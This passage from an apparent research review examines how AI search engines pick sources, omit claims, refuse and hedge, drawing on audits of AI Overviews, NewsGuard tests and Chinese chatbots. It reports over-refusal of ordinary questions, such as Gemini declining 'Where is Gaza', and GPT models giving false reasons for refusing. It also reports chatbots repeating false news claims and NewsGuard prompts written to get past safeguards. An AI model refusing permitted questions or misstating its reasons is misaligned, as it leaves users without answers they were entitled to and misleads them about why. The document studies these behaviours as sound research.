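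These pages often came from far down the rankings. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews used were not among the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were not even among the top 100. An engine might therefore skip the page in eighth place and use one from 150th. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with 11,500 queries in December 2025. Of all the pages that appeared in either the AI Overview or the ordinary results for a query, on average only 18% appeared in both.

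The selection also changes from one search to the next. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Some of that change reflects new pages and updated systems. But when Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice at the same moment, the overlap was still only 66% for AI Overviews and 78% for ordinary results. Small edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also changed the sources in AI Overviews more than those in ordinary results.

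So a real engine usually has some chance of reading a demoted page, but isn't certain to. The user has less control over the outcome than with a list of links, where they can scroll down to the eighth result. Scrolling can't add a page to an answer the engine has already written.

It isn't clear whether sites outside the mainstream gain or lose from this. Grossman and colleagues found that the first source cited in an AI Overview came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites 40.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the first ordinary search result. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found instead that AI search cited the top 1,000 sites more often, and little-visited sites less often, than ordinary search did. The two studies used different queries, countries and measures of popularity, any of which might explain the conflict.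 Popularity is also a poor guide to what a page claims, because popular and obscure sites alike can repeat or reject the consensus.

### Which sources an answer uses

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of sources and answers. It compares ordinary Google results, AI Overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model with and without web search, using 11,000 queries that Google users typed in around 2018. There are 1,000 queries on each of 11 topics, including science, religion, sports and politics.

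Google's first page had nine or ten links for almost every query. GPT-4o-mini with search cited a median of three sources. AI Overviews, which appeared for 57.8% of the queries, cited seven on average.

| | Google results | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per query | 9 to 10 | 7.0 (mean) | 3 (median) |
| Social media and forums, share of citations | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
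| Encyclopedias and reference works, share of citations | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| News, share of citations | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

The two AI systems draw on different parts of the web. The 100 domains that AI Overviews cited most often had a 68% overlap with the top 100 in Google's ordinary results, compared with only 25% for GPT-4o-mini. A claim that circulates mainly on Reddit would have some chance of reaching an AI Overview and almost none of reaching GPT-4o-mini through a citation.

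Huang and colleagues then tested whether the answers used the sources they cited. They had a language model break 1,100 answers from each system into short factual statements, about 16 per answer. They also downloaded the cited pages and split them into blocks of about 100 words. A second model scored how likely each block was to support each statement. If a source's average score was well below those of the answer's other sources, the answer had probably made little use of it.

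In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for their answers, while Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above it. So the list of citations can make an answer look more varied than it is. A user who sees Reddit among the sources may assume the answer reflects what people there said, when most of the text comes from elsewhere.

Government pages also scored below average, by 3.5 points in AI Overviews and 4.2 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, so the engines weren't simply favoring official sources. Length mattered more, with pages under 200 words scoring 17.7 points below average in AI Overviews. Many forum posts are short, so length may explain part of the forum gap. Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below average. This could hurt minority claims written as complaints about an official position, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that. They did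 find that adding search reduced hedging in the answers.

These figures call for caution because no person checked the automated scores, some pages couldn't be downloaded, and all the queries ran from one location. More importantly, the queries were general, not about minority claims. The type of source also doesn't show whether a claim is a minority one, since forum posts often repeat what experts think and scientific journals can publish minority claims. The study shows that answers use some kinds of source much less than others, but it doesn't show how often a minority claim disappears as a result.

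The median of three sources also comes from one small model, and current products cite more. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary websites. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, and Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini each averaged between seven and nine. On mental health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) found an average of 27.3 for ChatGPT and 13.4 for AI Overviews. An engine that cites 27 pages has more chances to include a minority claim than one that cites three.

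An AI answer may not cover more ideas than a page of links. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main ideas that came up for each query, then counted how many each system mentioned. Google's titles and snippets covered 78% of them and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%, so users usually lost little. The gap was wider for the queries where the systems agreed least, which tended to be vague or ambiguous, with median coverage of 67% for Google's results and 55% for AI Overviews.

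### Few people open the sources

How much the citations matter to exposure depends on whether the answer contains everything important and how often people open the citations. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. The researchers, from the Pew Research Center, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches.

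| What users did | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

For every 1,000 visits to a page with an AI Overview, people clicked a cited source about ten times, and those clicks were spread over several sources. If a minority claim appears on a cited page but not in the summary, almost nobody will see it by clicking through from the summary.

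The differences in ordinary clicks and ended sessions remained after the researchers controlled for query wording and differences between users, but this doesn't prove that the summaries caused them. Google may show summaries for questions with one-sentence answers, such as when a shop opens, which don't require further clicks. The 1% figure may be slightly low because the researchers collected the summaries several weeks after the searches and counted only the first three cited links.

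Even on search pages without an AI summary, people clicked a result in only 15% of visits. But a person who clicks nothing can still see ten titles and snippets from different sites, and these may disagree. An AI Overview highlights up to three sources on a desktop, and on a phone it may show none until the user taps for more.

Kirsten and colleagues measured this disagreement with questions that have a yes, no or mixed answer, such as whether it is rare for K-pop songs to have fully Korean titles. All ten Google results gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of the questions. The AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. A plain answer could be an improvement when the dissenting results are wrong or off topic, but the researchers didn't assess whether they were.

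However, when the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, the verdict changed for 9 to 27% of them, depending on the system. For example, an AI Overview correctly said that the Spanish province of Soria doesn't border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does. A person looking at ten links might notice the conflict and check a map, but someone who asks an answer engine once sees only one version and has no reason to suspect there is another.

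### What the model leaves out while writing

Retrieval explains only some omissions, because a model can also leave out a claim that it has read. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) use "hard censorship" for refusals, error messages and stock denials, and "soft censorship" for answers that leave out or play down something important. Examples of soft censorship would be an answer about Joseph Stalin that doesn't mention accusations of genocide, or one about Edward Snowden that leaves out his influence on privacy rules. They use the word "censorship" without assuming that anyone intended the omission.

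Omissions can't be counted directly, so Noels and colleagues had to decide what each answer should have contained. They began with 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures. Fourteen models made in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel wrote these in response to the prompt "Tell me about" and a name, given in up to six languages. Another model then checked each description against three lists: internationally banned crimes, human rights, and the United Nations' development goals. For each item, it recorded whether the description presented the person as having advanced it, harmed it, both or neither.

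The researchers then compared the models with each other. If at least 80% of the usable descriptions of a person mentioned an accusation, such as war crimes, they treated it as something an answer should include and classed leaving it out as soft censorship. They applied the same rule to praise. Refusals, which made up 3.3% of the responses, didn't count as omissions.

Every provider's models left out some of the expected accusations and praise, but the rates varied. In English, 64 figures born in Africa and 102 born in Asia outside China had at least one expected accusation of a crime. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan left out such an accusation for 28% of the African group and 26% of the Asian group, while GPT-4o did so for about 9% of each. Wenxiaoyan also stood out for figures born in China. It never refused to discuss them, but it left out an expected accusation for three of the nine who had one,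 a small sample.

Noels and colleagues report that GPT-4o left out an expected accusation for 23.4% of the 47 Russian-born figures who had one, while the Russian model YandexGPT did so for only 2.1%. These results don't support the idea that each model simply protects its own country's politicians. However, YandexGPT often refused to discuss Russian figures, and the omission rate covers only the answers it gave, so counting omissions alone would make it look unusually frank.

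Answer length is a serious complication. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Anthropic's Claude had some of the highest omission rates, but they also gave shorter answers on average. The study didn't control for length, so some of what it counted as censorship may just be brevity. Because most of the models were Western, the standard for what an answer should include was also largely Western, which could exaggerate the omissions of Chinese and Russian models.

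The 80% rule also makes the method poor at detecting missing minority claims, because Noels and colleagues measured only the omission of things that most models say. If only two of the 14 models mention a claim, the rule doesn't treat it as expected, so the other 12 can leave it out without affecting the results. If every model omits the same claim, the study won't detect the omission.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which language models summarized 1,000 people's opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. The participants had said whether they considered their own opinion a minority one, and every model represented the minority opinions less well than the others. The models were given all the opinions, so poor retrieval can't explain the gap. But a fair summary would give less room to a view that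 fewer people hold, and the test doesn't show how much less would be fair.

### When the fringe source wins

The choice of sources can also make a minority claim look much stronger than it is. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, using gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. For each topic, physicists on the team picked ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. The team then set up a version of ChatGPT to treat those papers as authoritative, without retraining the underlying model.

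Two experts marked the full answers out of ten for scientific correctness. The table has some of the questions.

| Question | Ordinary ChatGPT | ChatGPT relying on fringe papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Can a closed mathematical expression represent it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
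| Has LIGO, a US observatory, detected gravitational waves? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |

On all the gravitational wave questions, the fringe version scored between 0 and 2, and ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10. The fringe version scored low even when it gave the right yes-or-no answer. It said that gravitational waves exist and that LIGO had detected real signals, but denied that the signals were ripples in spacetime, so an audit that recorded only the "yes" would have passed these answers.

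Physicists don't know whether a deeper law explains the value of the fine structure constant. The fringe papers offered ten different explanations, including the packing of spheres, knots in spacetime and the golden ratio. In its reply about the constant, the chatbot listed all ten and concluded that it "can indeed be explained." A person who read the papers one by one might have wondered why the explanations differed, but the chatbot's summary made them sound like agreed results.

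Collins and colleagues did this deliberately, and they say there is no reason to think anyone would come across these chatbots at present. The physicists who chose the papers and wrote the questions also did the marking, and no members of the public took part. But the non-physicists on the team said they couldn't have spotted the difference without help. So the demonstration is little evidence of how often ordinary engines promote fringe science, but it does show that a non-expert can tell little from a fluent answer about how narrow its sources were.

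A milder version can happen by accident. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua several hours before it took place, and got an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. Only one of its several cited sources supported this, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. In a list of links, the post would have been one result among several, but the AI Overview presented its claim as fact.

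### Reasonable selection or suppression?

One defence of answer engines is that a short answer must leave things out. AI Overviews averaged 83 words in the study by Huang and colleagues, too few to hold the contents of seven web pages. People use these products because they don't want to read everything. An engine that mentioned every proposed remedy for a cold would be much less useful and would probably mislead people about which ones work.

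Brevity explains why an answer uses only a little of each source, but not why forum pages supply so much less than the other sources cited in the same answer. A word limit also doesn't determine which views an answer includes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes simulated debates in which AI agents played Swiss lawmakers and produced joint statements of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Overall, these statements covered more of the range of views within a party than the party's own press releases, which had no such limit. Press releases are a fairly low bar, since parties write them to present a united front, but the result suggests that coverage depends on the kind of text a model is producing as well as the length allowed.

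A short answer can also signal that a dispute exists without describing it. Aral and colleagues propose badges for contested claims, and argue that AI summaries should show when reputable sources disagree. A badge takes up almost no space, but someone would have to decide which claims get one, and labeling vaccine safety "contested" could mislead people as badly as false balance does.

Whether an omission is reasonable depends first on the question. An answer about when a child should have the measles vaccine can leave out the claim that vaccines cause autism, but an answer to a question about autism can't. It also depends on whether the missing fact would change what a reader concludes. A biography of a dictator can leave out his schooling, but even a short one is misleading if it leaves out the mass killings.

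To test whether brevity explains an omission, a researcher can ask for a longer answer or ask about the missing claim directly. If the claim then appears with a fair account of the evidence, lack of space was probably the reason. If the engine still avoids it, there is another reason. A researcher can also change one detail of the question, as Stanusch and colleagues did with elections. An engine that leaves out all untested remedies is following a rule that people can debate. If it leaves out only the ones that compete with a sponsor's product, or omits war crimes only when one government committed them, "suppression" is a fair word for it. Because answers vary so much between runs, either test needs many repetitions before a difference is meaningful.

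Outsiders would learn more if they could see which pages the engine had read. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied 13,929 answers from 11 search-enabled models, using logs from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten relevant websites per answer and cited a median of five. For GPT-4o, the two numbers were almost identical, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs listed only some of the sites the model had read. They want companies to provide a standard record of every retrieval step and of the sources the answer cites.

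Such a record would let an auditor tell whether the engine never found a page or read it and didn't use it, but not why the model left the claim out. To learn why, researchers would need to run the same question repeatedly with the page included and excluded, or with the same claim attributed to a different source. Only the companies can easily do this with their own products.

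## When do answer engines refuse, and what happens when they stop?

Refusals are easier to study than omissions, because users can usually see them and researchers can count them. They have become much rarer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of test prompts about the news in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, calls this a "structural tradeoff" and argues that the chatbots started searching the web, stopped declining questions and picked up falsehoods from the pages they found. The numbers only partly support this explanation, and other audits show that refusals had problems too.

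### Where refusals come from

A model can learn to refuse during training. After it has learned to write, people rate its responses and the company trains it to produce more of the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model can then refuse too many questions. In Zeff and Germain's *We Tested AI Censorship*, Micah Hill-Smith, who founded the research firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a law student researching crimes, who would have no use for a chatbot that refuses every question about crime.

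A separate filter can also block a question or an answer, and one seems to have stopped Microsoft's Copilot from discussing elections. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a filter that scores text for violence, sexual content, self-harm and other categories. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that ChatGPT runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through the endpoint.

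Companies also set rules for whole topics. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) found that in late 2024 Google's Gemini answered many political questions with a stock reply that began "I can't help with that right now" and suggested trying Google Search. A topic rule is easy to apply because nobody has to decide which claims are true, but it blocks accurate information along with false claims.

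Some refusals come from legal pressure. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the Chinese rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. It must also keep out illegal content by screening and by retraining its models. The regulator audits models' responses to politically sensitive questions for compliance.

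Governments can also push for fewer refusals. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI changed its moderation policy in February 2025 to prioritize "intellectual freedom," shortly after a new US administration took office. In July 2025, that administration announced that the federal government would sign contracts only for language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral." The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to political pressure.

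### Early chatbots refused whole topics

Companies have since replaced the models audited in 2024, but the audits show how topic rules worked in practice. Early that year, Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial questions to five chatbots. Gemini refused ten. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each refused the same three, which asked about popular pornography sites, hot-wiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused none. Gemini wouldn't even answer "Where is Gaza," a geography question that involves no minority claim. The test was small, with one attempt per question, and the journalists didn't present it as conclusive.

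FitzGerald and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology ran a larger audit between October and December 2024. They posed as a "casually curious" user who had heard about a conspiracy theory and wanted to know more. They asked seven chatbots between five and 15 questions on each of nine theories. Five were old, such as the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and four concerned recent events, including the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

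Gemini was the only chatbot that often avoided answering, giving stock replies to 36 of roughly 90 questions. It also did the least to correct false claims and point users towards reliable sources. Perplexity did both most consistently, so a chatbot could handle these questions well without avoiding them. But answering freely could also go badly. Grok had a "Fun Mode" that joked about whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, and it directed users who asked about 9/11 to websites that promote the conspiracy theory.

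The chatbots also responded more firmly to some theories than to others. They were good at correcting claims about 9/11 and Barack Obama's birth certificate, but weaker on the claim that Trump had staged the attempt on his life. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies build protections against particular well-known theories. They argue that these protections can't keep up with new theories, and would prefer chatbots to recognize conspiratorial ways of asking questions and push back firmly on any topic.

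That would cover theories nobody has listed yet, but it could also treat a reasonable suspicion as a conspiracy theory. In the audit, the chatbots were unusually willing to entertain several possibilities about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and the researchers think this probably reflects the many questions that are still open. A chatbot that pushed back on all of those possibilities would sometimes overstate what is known.

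Refusals could also depend on the user's language. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later Gemini) with political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search returned the information. Its refusals generally matched the Russian authorities' censorship guidelines, as described in leaked data from the Russian search company Yandex.

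A cautious rule about political leaders could have produced much the same pattern, so this isn't evidence that Google was following Russian orders. Either way, the effect on Russian speakers asking about Putin was the same. Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the Russian government's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny. It could therefore refuse to answer a user's questions about Putin but make false claims about his critics, which is arguably worse than refusing to discuss any of them.

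Chatbots other than Bard also showed a language gap. In NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), ten chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026) provide the clearest case of refusal under legal pressure. They compiled 145 questions about Chinese politics from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put each question 100 times to four Chinese models and five American ones. Most of the models date from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o represent 2025.

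BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%.

The law is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the Chinese models learned from Chinese text that censors had already stripped of sensitive events. If so, they should do much better in English. They did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A third possibility is that the Chinese models were less capable, but then they should also have struggled with the 30 less sensitive questions in the set, where the gap was much narrower.

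ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models, and the version tested predated the 2023 rules. This fits the legal explanation, although a single model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

Some answers did more damage than a refusal, which at least lets the user know to look elsewhere. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Noels and colleagues call this kind of omission soft censorship.

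About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek, but only 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate. An audit that counted only refusals would make DeepSeek look more open than BaiChuan. A company could also improve its score on such an audit by replacing honest refusals with evasive answers.

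### Refusals that change without notice

Most audits test a chatbot once, so they can't detect changes. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman that runs the same test every two weeks. It prompts models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, including gun policy and the death penalty. If a model doesn't repeat the text, the system usually counts a refusal.

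In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. Low rates are to be expected because an encyclopedia's prose is neutral. Repeating a page also differs from answering a question about it, so these figures don't show how often users met refusals in ordinary conversations.

The system is more useful for tracking change. It confirmed that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had said it would. It also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing text about abortion pills, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing people to sue anyone who distributes the pills by mail. Dai and colleagues treat the timing as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of a connection.

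The researchers also found that the models' stated reasons for refusing weren't reliable. In the first round, GPT-4.1 refused 166 pages, citing length for 103 of them. The researchers later shortened such pages to 19,000 characters and tried again. The GPT models repeated some of the shortened pages but still refused others as too long, even though they had repeated plenty of longer texts. They also sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license lets people reproduce its articles with attribution.

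### Did fewer refusals cause more false answers?

NewsGuard's audit is the main evidence on what happened as chatbots stopped refusing questions about the news. For each edition, NewsGuard picks ten false claims spreading in the news and gives every chatbot three prompts about each. According to Euronews (2025), one prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is a malicious attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts sort the replies into false claims, non-responses and debunks. With ten chatbots, each edition covers 300 replies.

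The table compares eight editions. The first row uses figures from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the others use NewsGuard's reports for August, October, November and December 2024 and June, July and August 2025. The last column shows false answers as a share of the prompts the chatbots answered.

| Edition | False | Non-response | Debunk | False, among answered prompts |
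|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and got 18 of those wrong, an error rate of 26%. If they had answered the other 31 with the same error rate, false answers would have made up 26% of all responses instead of 18%. By this estimate, the end of refusals accounts for about 8 of the 17 percentage points by which false answers rose. The other 9 points come from a higher error rate among the prompts that chatbots answered.

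This estimate assumes that the refused prompts were no harder than the others. They may well have been harder, since chatbots in 2024 often declined because the news was more recent than their training data. The end of refusals could explain the entire rise only if 17 of the 31 refused prompts, or 55%, had produced false answers, which is a high but possible rate.

Results for individual chatbots make this less likely. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had refused none of the prompts. A year later, it repeated false claims 47% of the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Claude answered every prompt in August 2025 and repeated false claims only 10% of the time, the same rate as the year before. These scores are rough because each chatbot gets only 30 prompts, so a single reply changes the score by more than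 three points.

The result depends even more on which months are compared. Between July 2024 and July 2025, false answers fell from 30% to 20%, although non-responses also fell, from 29% to 5%. Between November and December 2024, false answers rose from 27% to 40% while non-responses rose slightly. If refusals were preventing false answers, we would expect false answers to rise in the first period and fall in the second. Each edition tests different claims, so some editions are harder than others. NewsGuard suggests that the July 2025 results were good partly because there was less breaking news, and therefore fewer topics on which false stories had spread faster than fact-checks.

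In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a story spread that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that *The Telegraph*, which NewsGuard rates 75 out of 100 for reliability, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it rates 100, both carried the story. NewsGuard checked the flight records and found that none of the flights in question had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact.

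Downranking unreliable sites wouldn't have been enough here, because reputable ones had made the same mistake. Refusing to answer would have kept the chatbots from spreading the story. But they could have said that some newspapers had reported the flight and that nobody had confirmed it. That answer would have been accurate at the time, and more useful than a refusal to someone who had just read the story.

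### How bad is a refusal?

Whether chatbots got better or worse between the two Augusts depends partly on how refusals are scored. NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure, and by that standard the chatbots improved. Their combined failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release. An earlier NewsGuard audit of chatbots on Russian disinformation instead grouped 144 refusals with 245 debunks as replies that contained no misinformation, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

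A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let a debunk cost the user nothing, a refusal cost 1 and a false answer cost w. For every 100 prompts, the total cost is:

August 2024: 31 + 18w

August 2025: 35w

The two are equal when w = 31/17, or about 1.8. Anyone who thinks a false answer is more than 1.8 times as bad as a refusal should prefer the results from 2024. For a question about whether to stop taking a medicine, most people would probably put the ratio far above that. For a rumor about a politician's house, the ratio might be lower, since the user can easily check the rumor and little depends on the answer.

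The harm a refusal does also depends on what the user wants. A refusal can hurt someone with an honest question, but the public loses nothing when a chatbot refuses to write propaganda. In Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl's *Risky AI* (2026), NewsGuard asked three voice assistants to produce false claims as audio. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%. Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time, which it would be odd to call a failure.

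NewsGuard's monthly figures combine three kinds of prompt, from honest to malicious, so they don't show how often ordinary users got a false answer. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the mixture by saying that people use chatbots in all three ways. That is a fair reason to test all three, but they may not be equally common. NewsGuard also licenses its database of false claims to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

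NewsGuard's most recent public rate is from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), in which 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The public summary of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) doesn't include a rate. The January figure is lower than August 2025's, but the editions vary so much that this may not be a real improvement. The January figure also doesn't show whether chatbots did worse than search results, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search results did.

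Chatbots now answer many of the questions they used to avoid, but not always well. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. These errors could be anything from a wrong date to a conspiracy theory, so the figure isn't comparable with NewsGuard's.

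### Should a chatbot refuse to rate pseudo-science?

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, regret the loss of at least some refusals. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific reliability of a statement based on the ideas of Frank Salter, a former biologist whose ethnonationalist theories mainstream evolutionary biologists reject. The statement starts from the respectable idea that evolution can favor helping one's relatives, extends it to whole ethnic groups, and concludes that migration and mixing threaten a group's genetic continuity. The extension doesn't work because people within an ethnic group vary genetically about as much as people in different groups do.

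In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score in all 15 runs on its website. The stated reason was that a number would lend scientific credibility to a framing built on contested and ideologically loaded claims. Through the API, which developers use to connect their software to a model, the same version gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, in six of 20 runs that month and three of 20 in February 2026. No other model refused. Testing only one interface would have missed one model's refusals.

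The later versions that the researchers tested no longer refused. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the statement 15 on the website, and GPT-5.2 Chat gave it an average of 24.5 without refusing once. Scarso and colleagues say that refusal decayed "within one version cycle" in both families. That slightly overstates the evidence for Claude, because they tested its next release, Opus 4.5, only through the API, where Opus 4.1 hadn't refused either.

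They consider refusal the most defensible response in their data. They argue that a company can decline to censor an idea without vouching for it, and that a score places a claim on the same scale as established science. This worried them because a version of Grok gave the statement about 75 out of 100 through the API, while most other companies' models gave it between 15 and 40.

The prompt told the models to output a single number with no explanation or comment, which ruled out the most useful kind of answer. That format left no room to explain that evolution may favor helping close relatives, or why this doesn't carry over to ethnic groups. Claude and GPT-5.1 Chat broke the instruction by giving reasons, and one of GPT-5.1 Chat's refusals described the claims as scientifically unsupported. A reader would learn more from that explanation than from a bare 25 or Gemini's old stock reply,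 which may be why these refusals are attractive.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the claim that children directly inherit the muscles their parents build through exercise, which biologists reject. None of the models refused, and their average scores were between 0 and 5, so a model can reject a claim by giving it a low score instead of refusing. If a model scores one discredited claim but refuses to score another, it is presumably because the second is more offensive or harmful. That may be a good reason to treat the claim with care, but a user who already suspects a cover-up could take the refusal as a sign that the evidence is being hidden.

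In a 2025 preprint of their audit, FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that bluntly shutting down a user's questions may be nearly as damaging as endorsing a conspiracy theory, because corrections can backfire and entrench the belief. But the research they cite is about corrections, not refusals. Martel and Rand found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines even among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Backfiring is a reasonable worry, but there is little evidence for it here.

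There is better evidence that chatbots miss a chance to weaken belief in a conspiracy theory when they refuse to discuss it. The preprint also cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which extended chats with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in particular conspiracy theories by around 20%, an effect that lasted more than two months.

### How people react to a refusal

Some refusals are brief and unexplained, while others give a reason, point the user to an alternative, or criticize the request. Dai and colleagues summarize earlier user studies, which found that people generally like bare denials less than refusals that include explanations and alternatives.

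If someone asks how much of an unproven herbal extract to take for cancer, an answer engine could refuse without explanation, which gives them no information about the extract. It might instead refuse and explain that nobody has established a safe dose. It could also give a partial answer that withholds the dose but describes what researchers have tested, what side effects doctors have reported and which treatments have good evidence. The partial answer leaves out only the detail that could directly hurt the person, and still helps them judge the claim.

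However, people can like a refusal without learning anything from it. A polite explanation might even lead them to accept an unjustified refusal, and the GPT models' unreliable remarks about length and copyright show that this could happen. Preference studies also don't measure what people believe afterwards. The closest evidence comes from labels on social media posts, where people trusted short explanatory notes somewhat more than flags with no explanation.

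The effect on belief probably also depends on where people go next. Gemini's stock reply sent them to Google Search. That was probably fine for someone asking about 9/11, because few conspiracy pages reached Google's first page in 2021. Sending people to search is riskier with a new rumor, which is more likely to fall into a data void, where there are few reliable results. Experiments by Aslett and colleagues suggest that searching in those conditions can strengthen a false belief.

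## When does hedging inform the user?

An answer engine can avoid answering a question by filling its reply with phrases such as "it's complex" and "some people say." Hedges can also honestly express doubt, and the same word can serve either purpose. If a reply reads "This herbal blend may shorten colds," someone deciding whether to buy it would want to know whether that means one small trial found a benefit, the blend helps only some people, or nobody has tested it.

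A hedge is informative if it reflects the evidence and the reader can tell what is in doubt. "Nobody has run a trial of this blend, so its effect is unknown" meets both conditions, while "Opinions differ on herbal remedies" is true but meets neither. A rough check is whether the wording would have to change if the evidence did. Opinions would probably still differ after a large trial, so a reader can't tell from "Opinions differ" whether there has been one.

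Hedges and warning labels both add doubt to a claim, but a hedge is part of the answer's own sentence and may not show what is doubtful or why. Labels can be vague too, but an answer engine can easily explain the doubt, since it is already writing the sentence.

### Hedging to avoid a position

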